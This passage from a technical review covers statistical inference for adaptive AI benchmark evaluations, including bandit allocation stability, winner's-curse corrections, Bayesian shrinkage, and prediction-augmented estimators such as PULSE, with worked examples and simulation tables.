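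Stability also depends on how strongly the rule explores. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) considers rules whose index is the average plus q/√k. These rules are stable if q grows sufficiently faster than √(2 ln ln T), which is roughly the largest number of standard errors by which an average deviates from the true mean over a long run. They are unstable if q stays constant and the systems are identical, because a system that scores well by chance can keep getting most of the tests indefinitely.

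This result matters for AI evaluation because Zhou and colleagues ran UCB-E with a = 1, which makes its index the average plus 1/√k. The instability theorem applies to this rule when the systems are tied and items are drawn from an unlimited pool. In the same example of a lucky lead, A would get over 50% more than its equal share, however large the budget. The stability of standard UCB therefore doesn't justify using ordinary intervals after UCB-E with a = 1.

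Praharaj and Khamaru prove that nine other well-known rules, including MOSS and KL-UCB++, are also unstable. In simulations with two identical systems and 10,000 tests, ordinary intervals under these rules contained the true value far less often than they should. The rules' designers aimed to minimize worst-case regret summed over every test. Evaluators care about simple regret instead, so they can accept the additional exploration that makes a rule stable.

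More recent work changes the allocation rules. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) constructs algorithms that achieve near-optimal regret while keeping ordinary confidence intervals valid. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes Thompson sampling stable by adding optimism.

### Ties and batches

Evaluators often run many tests in parallel and update the allocation only between batches. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that, under this scheme, the ordinary estimate of the difference between two systems is not normally distributed when the systems are equally good, even with very large batches. This applies to Thompson sampling, UCB and epsilon-greedy (which usually tests the current leader but sometimes picks at random). If one system is better and each system's chance of being tested stays above a fixed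 minimum, the estimate is normal in large samples.

The result for UCB differs from Khamaru and Zhang's because the two apply to different settings. Standard UCB updates its allocation after every test, so it can soon correct an imbalance. In a batched evaluation, luck in the first batch determines the allocation of the whole second batch. If the number of batches is fixed, the second batch is a fixed share of the budget, however large the batches are.

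Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues show that for any batch size, some nonzero gap is small enough to make the normal approximation poor. In their simulations of Thompson sampling with 25 batches and a 5% floor, ordinary intervals contained the true value too rarely when the gap was small compared with the noise. Such gaps are likely when an evaluator compares prompts for the same model.

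Their remedy is to analyze each batch separately. Within a batch, the propensities are constant, so the ordinary theory applies given everything that happened before. The evaluator calculates the difference between A and B in each batch, divides it by its standard error, and combines the results. Each standardized error is approximately normal with a variance of one, regardless of how earlier batches went. The combined estimate weights each batch's difference by

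w = √(n_A · n_B / n),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of tests in the batch and n is their sum. With B batches, the 95% margin is 1.96σ√B divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose A passes 27 of 50 items in the first batch and B passes 23 of 50, a difference of 8 points. In the second batch, A gets 90 items and passes 54, while B gets 10 and passes 4, a difference of 20 points. The weights are 5 and 3, so the combined estimate is (5 × 8 + 3 × 20)/8 = 12.5 points. With σ = 0.5, its margin of error is 17.3 points. Pooling the batches would give a difference of 12.9 points with a nominal margin of 15.1, so the correction makes the interval about 15% wider.

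Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Hadad and colleagues' stabilizing weights in simulations with batches of 25 tests. With up to about 300 tests in total, the batch method controlled false positives more reliably. With 500 or more, both methods controlled false positives, and the stabilizing weights had slightly more power.

The batch method remains valid if scores drift between batches, as long as the drift affects both systems equally. Such drift could happen if later batches contain harder items or a grader becomes stricter. However, the method estimates differences and doesn't give an interval for either system's score.

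### Correcting the average without propensities

Deshpande and colleagues' method, W-decorrelation, needs no recorded propensities. It adjusts the plain average after the evaluation by giving a system's early tests more weight than its later ones. In the form that Hadad and colleagues give, the adjustment adds a weighted sum of the deviations from the system's average. The weight on the deviation after j earlier tests of the same system is

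(1/(1 + λ)) · (λ/(1 + λ))ʲ.

The tuning constant λ has to be small compared with the number of tests that every system is likely to get. Deshpande and colleagues based it on the smallest count that the rule produced in 95% of simulated runs.

Reweighting removes the bias but increases the variance, sometimes by a lot. If a system has many more than λ tests, its adjusted estimate is about as precise as an average of 2λ + 1 tests. With λ = 50, a leading system with 900 tests would have about the same margin of error as a system with 101.

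In Deshpande and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 tests, the corrected intervals were wider than ordinary ones but had better coverage, often reaching the stated level. They were narrower than intervals based on finite-sample bounds under UCB, but only at moderate confidence levels under Thompson sampling. Hadad and colleagues found that W-decorrelation had correct coverage but much more variance than their own method, and Zhang and colleagues found that it had very low power. W-decorrelation seems most useful when the allocation rule was deterministic or nobody recorded the propensities.

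### When the benchmark itself is fixed

The methods so far treat scores as random draws from a population. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, instead treat every possible score as fixed and the allocation as the only source of randomness. In a benchmark, this means each system already has a fixed score on every question. The evaluator goes through the questions once, giving each to one system chosen at random, to estimate each system's average over all the questions.

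Inverse propensity weighting is still unbiased for that average, and the questions no longer have to be in random order. Each question has its own chance of going to A, and dividing by that chance corrects for it even if the easiest questions come first. If Sⱼ is A's score on question j and eⱼ its propensity there, the variance of the estimate for n questions is exactly

(1/n²) · the sum over all questions of Sⱼ² · (E[1/eⱼ] − 1).

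As the propensities approach one, this falls to zero, as it should for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

The usual variance estimate is too large for this target. Suppose A passes half the questions and always has a propensity of 0.5. The true variance is 0.5/n, but the usual estimate averages 0.75/n, which makes the interval about 22% too wide. The extra 0.25 is the variance of A's scores across questions. An evaluator who wants to generalize to similar questions should keep the extra 0.25, provided the benchmark is a random sample of them.

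Predicting each score separately can reduce both the true variance and the excess. The predictions could come from any model fitted to earlier results, perhaps a low-rank one like PULSE. Li and Zhao used such predictions to estimate a difference between two treatments in a nonadaptive simulation with 2,000 units. When they also used the predictions to correct the variance estimate, the average interval width fell from 0.254 to 0.185, and coverage fell from 99.6% to 94.5%.

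The order of the questions does matter for Hadad and colleagues' stabilizing weights, which favor periods when a system's propensity is high. Li and Zhao simulated two systems whose scores rose steadily over 200 units, with true averages of about 100 and 200. After the first 50 units, the leader had a propensity of 0.8. The stabilizing weights overstated the difference by 17, while the bias of plain inverse weighting was below 1. Evaluators can avoid this on a fixed benchmark by shuffling the questions, but not if the drift has an outside cause, such as a company updating its model during the evaluation.

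Li and Zhao's normal approximation needs a higher exploration floor than Hadad and colleagues' method. For bounded scores, the lowest propensity should shrink more slowly than 1/√n. They simulated four floors with the same rising scores:

| Lowest propensity at unit t | Value at unit 200 | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.3) | 20% | 94.9% | 96 |
| t^(−0.5) | 7.1% | 94.5% | 127 |
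| t^(−0.7) | 2.5% | 88.6% | 186 |
| t^(−0.9) | 0.8% | 75.4% | 263 |

With the lowest floor, the intervals were the widest and also the least reliable, because a few scores with enormous weights dominated the estimate.

Ties between systems remain a difficulty. Li and Zhao's conditions require the propensities either to converge or to depend only on recent results, so that the variance settles. Neither is guaranteed when two systems are tied and the allocation rule uses their full history. An evaluator could meet the second condition by basing each choice on a limited window of recent scores, but this would ignore older evidence about which system is better.

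All of these intervals are for a system, or a pair of systems, chosen before the evaluation. Weighting by the propensities corrects for how the evaluator allocated the tests, but not for reporting only the system with the highest estimate. Hadad and colleagues suggest using their approximately normal estimates in a separate correction for selecting the highest one, such as the correction by Andrews and colleagues.

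## Correcting for having picked the winner

The winner's curse arises even when every system gets the same number of tests, and that case is the easiest to measure.

### The size of the error under equal testing

Suppose each system's average has a standard error of s = 2 points, which is what 625 items give at a score of 50%, and the errors are independent and normal. With two tied systems, the higher average equals the midpoint of the two averages plus half the distance between them. The midpoint is correct on average. The distance is the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation s√2, and its mean is 2s/√π. The winner's score is therefore too high by an average of

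s/√π = 0.564 × 2 ≈ 1.1 points.

For ten tied systems, the earlier figure of 1.54 standard errors amounts to about 3.1 points.

The earlier figure for the ordinary 95% interval's coverage left out misses on the low side. These happen when all the averages are more than 1.96 standard errors too low, so the exact coverage for m tied systems is

0.975ᵐ − 0.025ᵐ.

Coverage is exactly 95% for two systems and about 78% for ten. When the interval misses, it is too high 79 times out of 80 with two systems and almost always with ten.

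The winner's score is overstated most when the two systems are equally good. If one is truly g points better, the winner's average exceeds its own true score by (s/√π)·exp(−g²/4s²). With s = 2, the overstatement falls from 1.1 points at a tie to 0.9 when the gap is 2 points, 0.4 when it is 4 and 0.02 when it is 8.

Giving every system the same items also helps. Items that happen to be easy raise all the averages together, so they don't affect which system wins. In the earlier example of two systems that disagree on a fifth of the items, their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If ten tied systems all have that correlation, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), which reduces it from 3.1 points to 1.9, and the ordinary interval's coverage rises to about 87%.

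### Why the bias can't simply be subtracted

An evaluator who knew the true gap could subtract the right amount. Using the observed gap in the formula instead gives too small a correction, on average, when the systems are tied, because their observed scores still differ by chance. With s = 2, the observed scores of two tied systems differ by 2.3 points on average, and the estimated correction averages 0.8 points instead of 1.1. A bootstrap correction does roughly the same thing, since it resamples the results and treats the observed scores as true. For tied systems, more tests shrink the standard error and the average observed gap in proportion, so the correction removes about 71% of the bias at any sample size.

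The highest true score, μ_max, is a difficult target because it has a kink where two systems tie. If A and B are tied, μ_max rises by one point when A improves by one point, but doesn't change when A gets worse. Standard large-sample theory approximates the target by a straight line near the true scores, and no straight line fits a kink. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter proved in 2012 that for this kind of target, which statisticians call non-regular, no estimator can be approximately unbiased at the tie and at all nearby values, even in large samples.

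Valid intervals for μ_max are still possible, but they have to be conservative in some cases. Berman and colleagues propose an interval whose critical value depends on a preliminary test of whether the systems look tied. They prove that its coverage approaches 95% for any fixed gap between systems, but not uniformly over all gaps, so coverage may still fall below 95% when the gap is small compared with the standard error.

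### Simultaneous and conditional intervals

A simultaneous interval avoids the kink by covering every system at once. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among ten systems raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, and the margin from 3.9 points to 5.6. For a hundred systems, the margin is 7.0 points. But systems with no real chance of winning widen the winner's interval as much as close rivals do.

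A conditional interval instead accounts for A having won. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, A's average is x, and the runner-up's is L. If A had scored below L, another system would have won, so given the win and the other systems' scores, A's average follows a normal distribution with everything below L cut off (a truncated normal). The interval contains every true score μ for which x lies between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. The μ that puts x at the median is a point estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

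When the race is close, this interval can extend very far down. If A's true score were far below L, A would seldom win, but when it did, it would almost certainly win by a tiny amount. A tiny winning margin is therefore compatible with a very low true score. For a small winning margin d = x − L, the lower end of the interval is at roughly

L − 3.7·s²/d.

With s = 2, it is about 15 points below L when the winning margin is 1 point, and about 74 points below when the margin is 0.2 points. Very small winning margins are common enough that the average length of the interval is infinite, as Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb proved for intervals of this kind. The same effect made Andrews and colleagues' conditional intervals for neighborhoods six times as wide as their marginal ones.

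*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the winner's true score is above 60%, and computes a p-value for each of ten systems under the null hypothesis that its true score is at most 60%. At the 5% level, the simultaneous method succeeds if the smallest p-value is below 0.005. The conditional method succeeds if the smallest p-value is less than 5% of the second smallest. If the two smallest p-values are 0.001 and 0.01, the simultaneous method succeeds and the conditional one fails. The conditional method can do better only if some of the other systems' true scores are well below 60%.

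Conditional inference also relies more heavily on normality. In simulations in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) where the data were only approximately normal, conditional intervals were much narrower than simultaneous ones but missed the true value too often. Their coverage improved as the sample grew. We should expect this problem with pass-or-fail scores near 0% or 100%.

### The hybrid and the zoom correction

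Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method limits how far the conditional interval can extend. It first builds a simultaneous interval using a small part of the error rate, usually a tenth, so for 95% confidence this interval has 99.5% coverage. It then repeats the conditional calculation, conditioning on both A's win and the first interval containing the true value. This keeps the final interval within the first. The tradeoff is that the method loses conditional coverage, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes, and guarantees only marginal coverage.

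Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, use the zoom correction to reduce how much systems with almost no chance of winning widen the winner's confidence interval. A weak system can overtake one that is truly Δ points better only if their two errors add up to at least Δ, so at least one error must be Δ/2 or more. This almost never happens when Δ is large. The zoom correction therefore allows each weak system an error of up to Δ/2, which uses very little of the 5%, and divides the rest among the systems that could plausibly win.

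The true gaps are unknown, so the procedure has to work from the observed ones. A simple version for the lower end of the interval goes as follows:

1. Compute the simultaneous margin r for all the systems still under consideration.
2. Take the one with the lowest average. If it is no more than 4r behind the winner, stop and use r as the lower margin.
3. Otherwise, remove it. Subtract from the remaining error rate the probability that a single error exceeds (gap − r)/3, and return to step 1.

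A similar loop gives the upper margin, removing a system once it is more than 2r behind. Suppose the winner has 73%, the runner-up is close and eight other systems each have 45%. The first margin is 5.6 points, and the weakest system is 28 points behind, which is more than 4 × 5.6 ≈ 22.5. Removing it uses about 0.0002 of the 0.05. After eight removals, 0.0488 remains for two systems, and the margin is 4.5 points.

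The table shows 95% intervals for this winner, with s = 2 and independent errors, for three positions of the runner-up.

| Method | Runner-up at 69% | Runner-up at 72% | Runner-up at 72.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (not valid for the winner) | 69.1–76.9 | 69.1–76.9 | 69.1–76.9 |
| Simultaneous | 67.4–78.6 | 67.4–78.6 | 67.4–78.6 |
| Conditional | 68.3–76.9 | 58.0–76.6 | 0–75.1 |
| Hybrid | 68.2–77.0 | 66.1–76.7 | 66.0–75.2 |
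| Zoom | 68.5–77.5 | 68.5–77.5 | 68.5–77.5 |

The zoom interval has the highest lower end here because eight of the ten systems are so weak. The hybrid interval's first step still counts those eight. If they were only 15 points behind, the lower half of the zoom interval would be no shorter than that of the simultaneous interval.

Zrnic and Fithian simulated 10 to 1,000 candidates, sometimes with all of them tied for best. Conditional intervals were often very wide and varied a lot. The hybrid did about as well as the zoom correction but became more conservative with many candidates. Zrnic and Fithian still consider the hybrid the most powerful choice when scores are approximately normal with known correlations, and they suggest using the zoom correction as its first step. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid's intervals too conservative in their simulations.

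The zoom correction does not require knowing how the errors are related, which helps on benchmarks where all the models answer the same questions. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to image classifiers on the ImageNet data set and to language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. It gave shorter intervals than the full simultaneous correction in all four comparisons. It also produces a set of systems that contains the truly best one with the stated probability, here 90%. That set had six models by win rate, compared with nine under the full simultaneous correction, and one instead of two by Bradley–Terry score, a rating computed from the pairwise votes. Both methods left the same three models by the usual ImageNet accuracy.

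The zoom interval for the winner is also a valid interval for μ_max under a mild symmetry condition, which the version above meets. The method is therefore useful to a regulator who cares about the best available system as well as the reported one.

### Testing the winner again

The simplest correction is to choose the winner, run it on items that played no part in the choice, and report only the new score. The ordinary interval is then valid because the winner was fixed before the new items were scored. This holds however the evaluator chose the winner.

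Retesting only the winner adds little to the total number of tests when there are many systems. Suppose ten systems have had 625 tests each, for a total of 6,250. Another 625 tests of the winner add 10% to the total and, on their own, give a margin of 3.9 points at a score of 50%. The evaluator would have to double every system's tests to reduce the simultaneous margin from 5.6 points to 3.9. If the total has to stay at 6,250, each system can have 568 tests and the winner another 568, for a margin of 4.1 points.

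With only two systems, the advantage disappears. Dividing 1,250 tests into three equal parts gives a margin of 4.8 points on the fresh part, compared with 4.5 for the simultaneous interval on all the data.

The fresh items must be new draws from the same population. Rerunning the same benchmark removes the luck in the system's random answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. The evaluator also has to accept the result, because switching to the runner-up after a disappointing score would make the fresh items part of the selection.

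Cross-fitting is meant to recover the discarded data. The evaluator splits the results in half, picks a winner on each half, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores. Berman and colleagues found that this had the least bias for the selected system when the options were similar, while the uncorrected average was best when they were far apart. But if the two halves produce different winners, the average combines scores from two different systems.

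Fresh scores also have to come from real runs. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined studies that use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. They simulated placing refugees in cities so that no policy could beat random assignment, yet the usual model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data doesn't solve this, because the model's errors are systematic and searching for a good policy selects the cases where the model is too optimistic. Splitting does work when the evaluator compares a few options by their actual average outcomes. A benchmark score in which a model has filled in some of the results, as in UCB-E-LRF, is closer to the model-based case.

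### Combining both stages

Reporting only the fresh score discards what the evaluator learned about the winner in the first stage. Clinical trials have the same problem in a "drop-the-losers" design, where researchers try several treatments, keep the one that performs best and test it on new patients. In 1989, Arthur Cohen and Harold Sackrowitz showed how to estimate the winner's effect without bias using data from both stages.

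Suppose both stages have the same number of tests per system and a standard error of s. Let P be the winner's average over the two stages together and L the runner-up's first-stage average. The estimate is

P − (s/√2) · φ(w)/Φ(w), with w = √2·(P − L)/s,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The formula is the expected value of the fresh score, given P and the fact that the winner's first-stage average was above L. The fresh score is unbiased, so this expected value is too, and it varies less.

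For example, suppose s is 2 points and the winner scores 73% in the first stage and 71% in the second, for a pooled average of 72%. If the runner-up scored 72% in the first stage, then w = 0, the correction is 1.1 points and the estimate is 70.9%. If the runner-up scored only 65%, the correction is practically zero and the estimate is 72.0%. The evaluator's benefit from the first stage grows with the winner's lead, from almost none when it barely won to the full benefit when it was far ahead.

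The estimate is unbiased even among the evaluations that a particular system wins. But it assumes normal errors, selection based only on the first-stage averages, and stage sizes set in advance. In 2014, Jack Bowden and Ekkehard Glimm extended the approach to several rounds of elimination, the structure that successive rejects uses.

### Which corrections survive adaptive allocation

Under UCB-E or Thompson sampling, the number of tests a system gets depends on its scores. The plain averages then don't have fixed standard errors, and the winner's average no longer follows the truncated normal distribution that the conditional and hybrid intervals depend on. The zoom correction doesn't require normality, but it needs a limit on how often each error exceeds a given size, which an adaptively collected average doesn't automatically have. Close races, where selection matters most, are also the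 hardest case for allocation. In a later paper, *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits* (2023), Hirano and Porter note that when treatments are equally effective, standard bandit rules don't settle on a fixed share for each treatment.

Two of the corrections remain valid under any allocation rule. The simultaneous interval does if the evaluator builds it from confidence sequences, and a fresh test of the winner does if the test's sample size doesn't depend on the test's own results.

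If the evaluation runs in large batches, the last batch can serve as the fresh test. In *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, Chen and Andrews (2023) assume that the evaluator chooses when to stop, how to allocate the final batch, and which system to report before that batch runs. The ordinary interval from the final batch alone has the right conditional coverage, even if the earlier decisions were improvised. They prove that, without further restrictions, no method with the same guarantee can improve on this interval.

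Many rules, however, depend only on the differences between systems, so adding five points to every average would not change their decisions. Epsilon-greedy testing is one such rule, as is Thompson sampling with a flat normal prior. Dropping any system that scores below 40% is not, because that decision depends on the level of the scores. For rules that use only differences, the earlier batches provide one more usable number, the sum of all the averages weighted by their precision. Under normality, this sum is statistically independent of all the differences, so the selection can't have distorted it. It shows how high the systems score as a group, but not which one is better. With two systems and two batches that both split the tests equally, using it reduces the variance of the winner's estimate by a quarter, which makes the interval 13% narrower.

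If the evaluator knows the exact rule and can write its decisions as comparisons of weighted averages, they can use more of the early data with a more detailed calculation, which generalizes the truncated normal interval to several rounds of decisions.

Chen and Andrews simulated three tied systems in four batches of 200 tests. They computed intervals for the system with the highest average after three batches. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that missed the true value, and their average margin on a scale from 0% to 100%.

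| Method | Misses, Thompson sampling | Margin | Misses, epsilon-greedy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last batch only | 4.9% | 8.8 | 5.1% | 7.8 |
| Last batch plus the usable sum | 5.0% | 7.9 | 5.0% | 7.0 |
| Calculation for the exact rule | not applied | – | 5.0% | 6.2 |
| Batch-by-batch method of Zhang, Janson and Murphy | 7.1% | 5.1 | 7.0% | 5.1 |
| Betting confidence sequence for one system | 0.6% | 10.5 | 0.5% | 11.0 |

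The batch-by-batch method gives much narrower intervals than the confidence sequence. Its intervals reliably contain the true value for a system named in advance, but they miss it too often for a system picked as the winner. The confidence sequence wasn't corrected for selection either. It rarely missed because it was very wide, so its low miss rate doesn't show that an evaluator can skip the correction.

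### Selection by any rule

An evaluator may want to report several systems, or may be unable to say in advance how they will choose. Ordinary intervals can fail badly in these cases. In *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022) give the example of a scientist who tests several vaccines and reports only the 95% intervals that lie entirely above zero. If none of the vaccines works, every reported interval excludes the true effect, which is zero.

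Their method applies to intervals built from e-values, which include the betting intervals and Hoeffding's. An e-value is the single-number version of an e-process, so its expected value under the hypothesis is also at most one. If the evaluator starts with K systems and reports k of them, each reported interval gets the confidence level

1 − 0.05·k/K.

The expected share of reported intervals that miss, the false coverage rate, is then at most 5%. Let Eᵢ be the e-value against system i's true score. System i's reported interval misses only if Eᵢ is at least K/(0.05k), which makes 0.05k·Eᵢ/K at least one. The number of misses is therefore at most the sum of 0.05k·Eᵢ/K over the k reported systems. Dividing by k, the share of misses is at most 0.05/K times the sum of the reported systems' e-values. Adding the unreported systems' e-values cannot lower that sum, and all K e-values together have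 an expected value of at most K, so the expected share is at most 0.05.

The argument holds regardless of how the evaluator chose the k systems or how their scores are related. Xu and colleagues point out that it also applies at stopping times and under bandit sampling. For ordinary intervals, the corresponding method of Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli has to divide the error rate by a further 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K when the selection rule is unknown, a factor of about 5.2 for a hundred systems.

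For a single winner, k = 1 and the level is 1 − 0.05/K, the same level that dividing the error rate among all the systems gives. Intervals become narrower when the evaluator reports a longer list. If an evaluator reports the top ten of a hundred systems after 500 tests each, the mixture bound gives a margin of 8.4 points at the new level, compared with 9.8 for simultaneous coverage. The guarantee is weaker than simultaneous coverage because one wrong interval in a list of ten counts as only a tenth of a failure.

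Xu and colleagues also show that the 5% limit can't be tightened in general. In their example, a scientist screens all the candidates, continues only with the promising ones, and stops testing each of those when the evidence is strong. As the true effects approach zero from below, the false coverage rate approaches 5%. Adaptive evaluations often follow the same two steps.

### The Bayesian answer

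A Bayesian would say that no correction is necessary. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution for the true scores and multiplies it by the probability of everything observed. For each test, that probability is the product of two factors, the chance that the allocation rule chose this system given the earlier results, and the chance of the resulting score given the system's true score. Given the earlier results, the first factor doesn't depend on the true scores, so it cancels. The same data therefore give the same posterior distribution whether the evaluator used UCB-E, stopped early or tested everything equally. Choosing to report the highest score adds no information either, because which score is highest is already clear from the data.

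The argument is correct, but a 95% posterior interval, called a credible interval, has a different guarantee from a confidence interval. If the true scores came from the prior, then over many evaluations, 95% of the winners' credible intervals would contain the winner's true score. For a particular set of true scores, coverage can be much lower. With a flat prior and normal errors, the credible interval is the same as the ordinary interval, and its coverage for the best of ten tied systems is still 78%. This is consistent with the 95% guarantee because a flat prior gives a ten-way tie almost no probability.

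A more informative prior lowers the winner's estimated score, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the prior for each system is normal with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard error is also 2 points. The posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the observed average, so a winner that scored 73% gets an estimate of 71.5%, with a margin of 2.8 points. This interval is narrower than the ordinary one, and it has the right coverage if the prior is right. But shrinkage is least reliable for systems that really are exceptional. If a system's true score is 76%, three standard deviations above the prior mean, the interval covers it only about 41% of the time.

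Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores. If ten systems' average scores vary no more than their standard errors predict, the estimated spread of true scores is close to zero, and the method pulls the winner almost all the way to the group average. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is unreliable when there are few systems, and that shrinkage can underestimate a system that is far better than the rest.

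Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reduce the pull on extreme results. Their hybrid combines shared and individual shrinkage and is unrelated to Andrews and colleagues' method. If d is the distance of an observed score from the prior mean and τ² is the estimated prior variance, it replaces τ² with

(d² + τ²)/4.

In the example, τ² is 4. A winner with 73% moves to 71.3%, about the same as before. A winner with 80% moves only to 78.7%, while ordinary shrinkage would move it to 75%.

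Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments at Meta that the company later repeated with new participants. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12% compared with the uncorrected estimates, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. All three methods had approximately correct interval coverage, so the real data support the claim of better estimates more than the claim of better intervals. In simulations with a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage eliminated the selection bias. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, but the hybrid still improved on the uncorrected estimate.

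Bayesian methods are already used to decide when to stop an AI evaluation. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the credible interval is narrow enough. Pilditch justifies this with the stopping rule principle, the part of the argument above about when to stop. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Stopping early changed the score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

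These results show that stopping early hardly changed the estimates, but they don't establish coverage. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail scores, 94% credible intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and says that the tool guarantees the width of the interval, not its coverage.

Pass-or-fail scores raise a further difficulty because their intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%, so a system that starts with a lucky run of passes tends to reach the required width sooner. When the estimated score is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the interval width by five before checking whether to stop, so that rare successes have more chance to appear. It has no matching rule for very high scores.

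A posterior also protects against selection only if its model matches what the evaluator selected. According to Mudd and colleagues, if a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass a threshold, the usual posterior for each launched change needs no adjustment, given a correct prior. They say the posterior does need adjusting if the company tests one change several times and keeps only the tests that pass. Running the same AI system on a benchmark several times and reporting only its best run is selection of this second kind.

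## Fixed benchmarks, chosen items and predicted scores

Most of the intervals so far are based on random draws from an unlimited supply of items. But a benchmark is a finite list, and evaluators usually run each question only once, so each run leaves one fewer unknown result. Once they have run every question, they know the benchmark score exactly.

If an evaluator tests K of n questions at random and never repeats one, the variance of the average score is

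(σ²/K) · (n − K)/(n − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the system's scores across the whole list. The first factor is the ordinary one, and the second falls to zero as K approaches n. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also use a limit that needs no statistics. If a system has passed P of N questions and failed Z, its benchmark score must lie between P/N and 1 − Z/N. The table shows both for a benchmark of 500 questions and a system that gets half of them right.

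| Questions tested | Ordinary margin (points) | Margin for the finite list (points) | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 10–90% |
| 250 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 25–75% |
| 450 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 45–55% |
| 490 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 49–51% |
| 500 | 4.4 | 0 | 50% |

If a system answers every question on a fixed benchmark, its score on that benchmark is exact, however the evaluator allocated the tests and even if they reported the system because it won. The winner's curse applies when the score is used to predict accuracy on similar questions (NIST's generalized accuracy), since a system can win because the benchmark's questions happen to suit it.

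Accounting for the benchmark's fixed number of questions narrows the confidence interval little at the start. After 5% of the questions, the margin of error is only about 2.5% smaller than the ordinary one. Adaptive evaluations test most systems on only a similarly small share of the questions, so researchers have tried using predictions for the untested ones.

### Predicting the untested questions

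UCB-E-LRF includes predicted scores in its final averages, so any systematic error in the predictions biases those averages. PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues, also uses low-rank predictions but corrects them with real scores.

Each system and each question gets a list of numbers (100 in the experiments). The evaluator multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the system answers the question correctly. The questions' numbers come from older models' results on the same benchmark and stay fixed. The new systems' numbers come from their scores so far, and the evaluator refits them at regular intervals.

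A rule of the UCB-E type picks the next system, and the evaluator draws one of its untested questions at random. Suppose u questions are untested, Ŝⱼ is the predicted score on question j, and J is the question drawn. The estimate from this step is

θ = (1/n) · [sum of the scores seen before + λ · (sum of the predictions for the u untested questions) + u · (S_J − λŜ_J)],

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The last term is a correction like the one in the augmented estimator. Every untested question is equally likely to be J, so its expected value is the sum of S − λŜ over all of them, which cancels the weighted predictions and leaves the true scores. As before, θ is unbiased only if the predictions and λ come from the history.

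Suppose a system has answered four questions of a ten-question benchmark and got three right. It would get three of the other six right, so its true score is 60%. The prediction for each of those six is 0.6, and counting the predictions as if they were actual results gives (3 + 3.6)/10 = 66%. With λ = 1, a right answer on the next question gives an estimate of (6.6 + 6 × 0.4)/10 = 90%, and a wrong one gives (6.6 − 6 × 0.6)/10 = 30%. These are equally likely and average 60%. If the predictions had been 0.9 for the three questions the system would get right and 0.1 for the other three, the two possible estimates would have been 66% and 54%. More informative predictions keep the average at 60% and bring the two estimates much closer together.

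PULSE reports the plain average of a system's estimates from all the steps at which it was tested, so the reported figure can differ from the system's actual score even after the system has answered every question. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, the system gets one right, and λ is zero. The first estimate is 100% or 0%, the second is exactly 50%, and their average is 75% or 25%. With 500 questions and no predictions, the reported figure would still have a standard error of about 1.3 points after the last question. Tolochinsky and colleagues prove that good predictions reduce the variance, but their proof compares the variance due to the latest question alone with the variance of the whole observed average, so it doesn't rule out this error. An evaluator should report the observed average for any system that has completed the benchmark.

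### How much to trust the predictions

The best λ is the covariance between the true and predicted scores on the untested questions, divided by the variance of the predictions. If ρ is the correlation between the true and predicted scores, this choice multiplies the variance of the correction term by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.6 removes 36% of that variance.

The evaluator can't compute that λ, because it depends on scores nobody has seen. PULSE uses

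λ = 1 − F·Z̄/(u·Φ),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here F is the sum of the predictions for the untested questions, Φ is the sum of their squares, and Z̄ is the average of the past correction terms. If the predictions have been too low, the corrections have been positive and λ falls.

This rule can fail to filter out useless predictions. If the predictions are right on average but unrelated to which questions the system gets right, the corrections average about zero, so λ stays near one even though the best value is zero. The estimate is still unbiased but varies more than it would without predictions.

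### What the error bound covers

The errors of the single-step estimates behave like winnings in a fair game, or martingale, so their sum obeys Freedman's inequality, which bounds such sums in terms of their variance. Theorem 1 applies it to one system at one fixed step. If μ̂ is the system's estimate and μ its true score, then

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε and the system has had exactly K tests) ≤ 2·exp(−ε² / (2(v/(Kn²) + 2ε/(3K)))).

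Here v is a cap on the average variance of the correction terms, given the history before each one.

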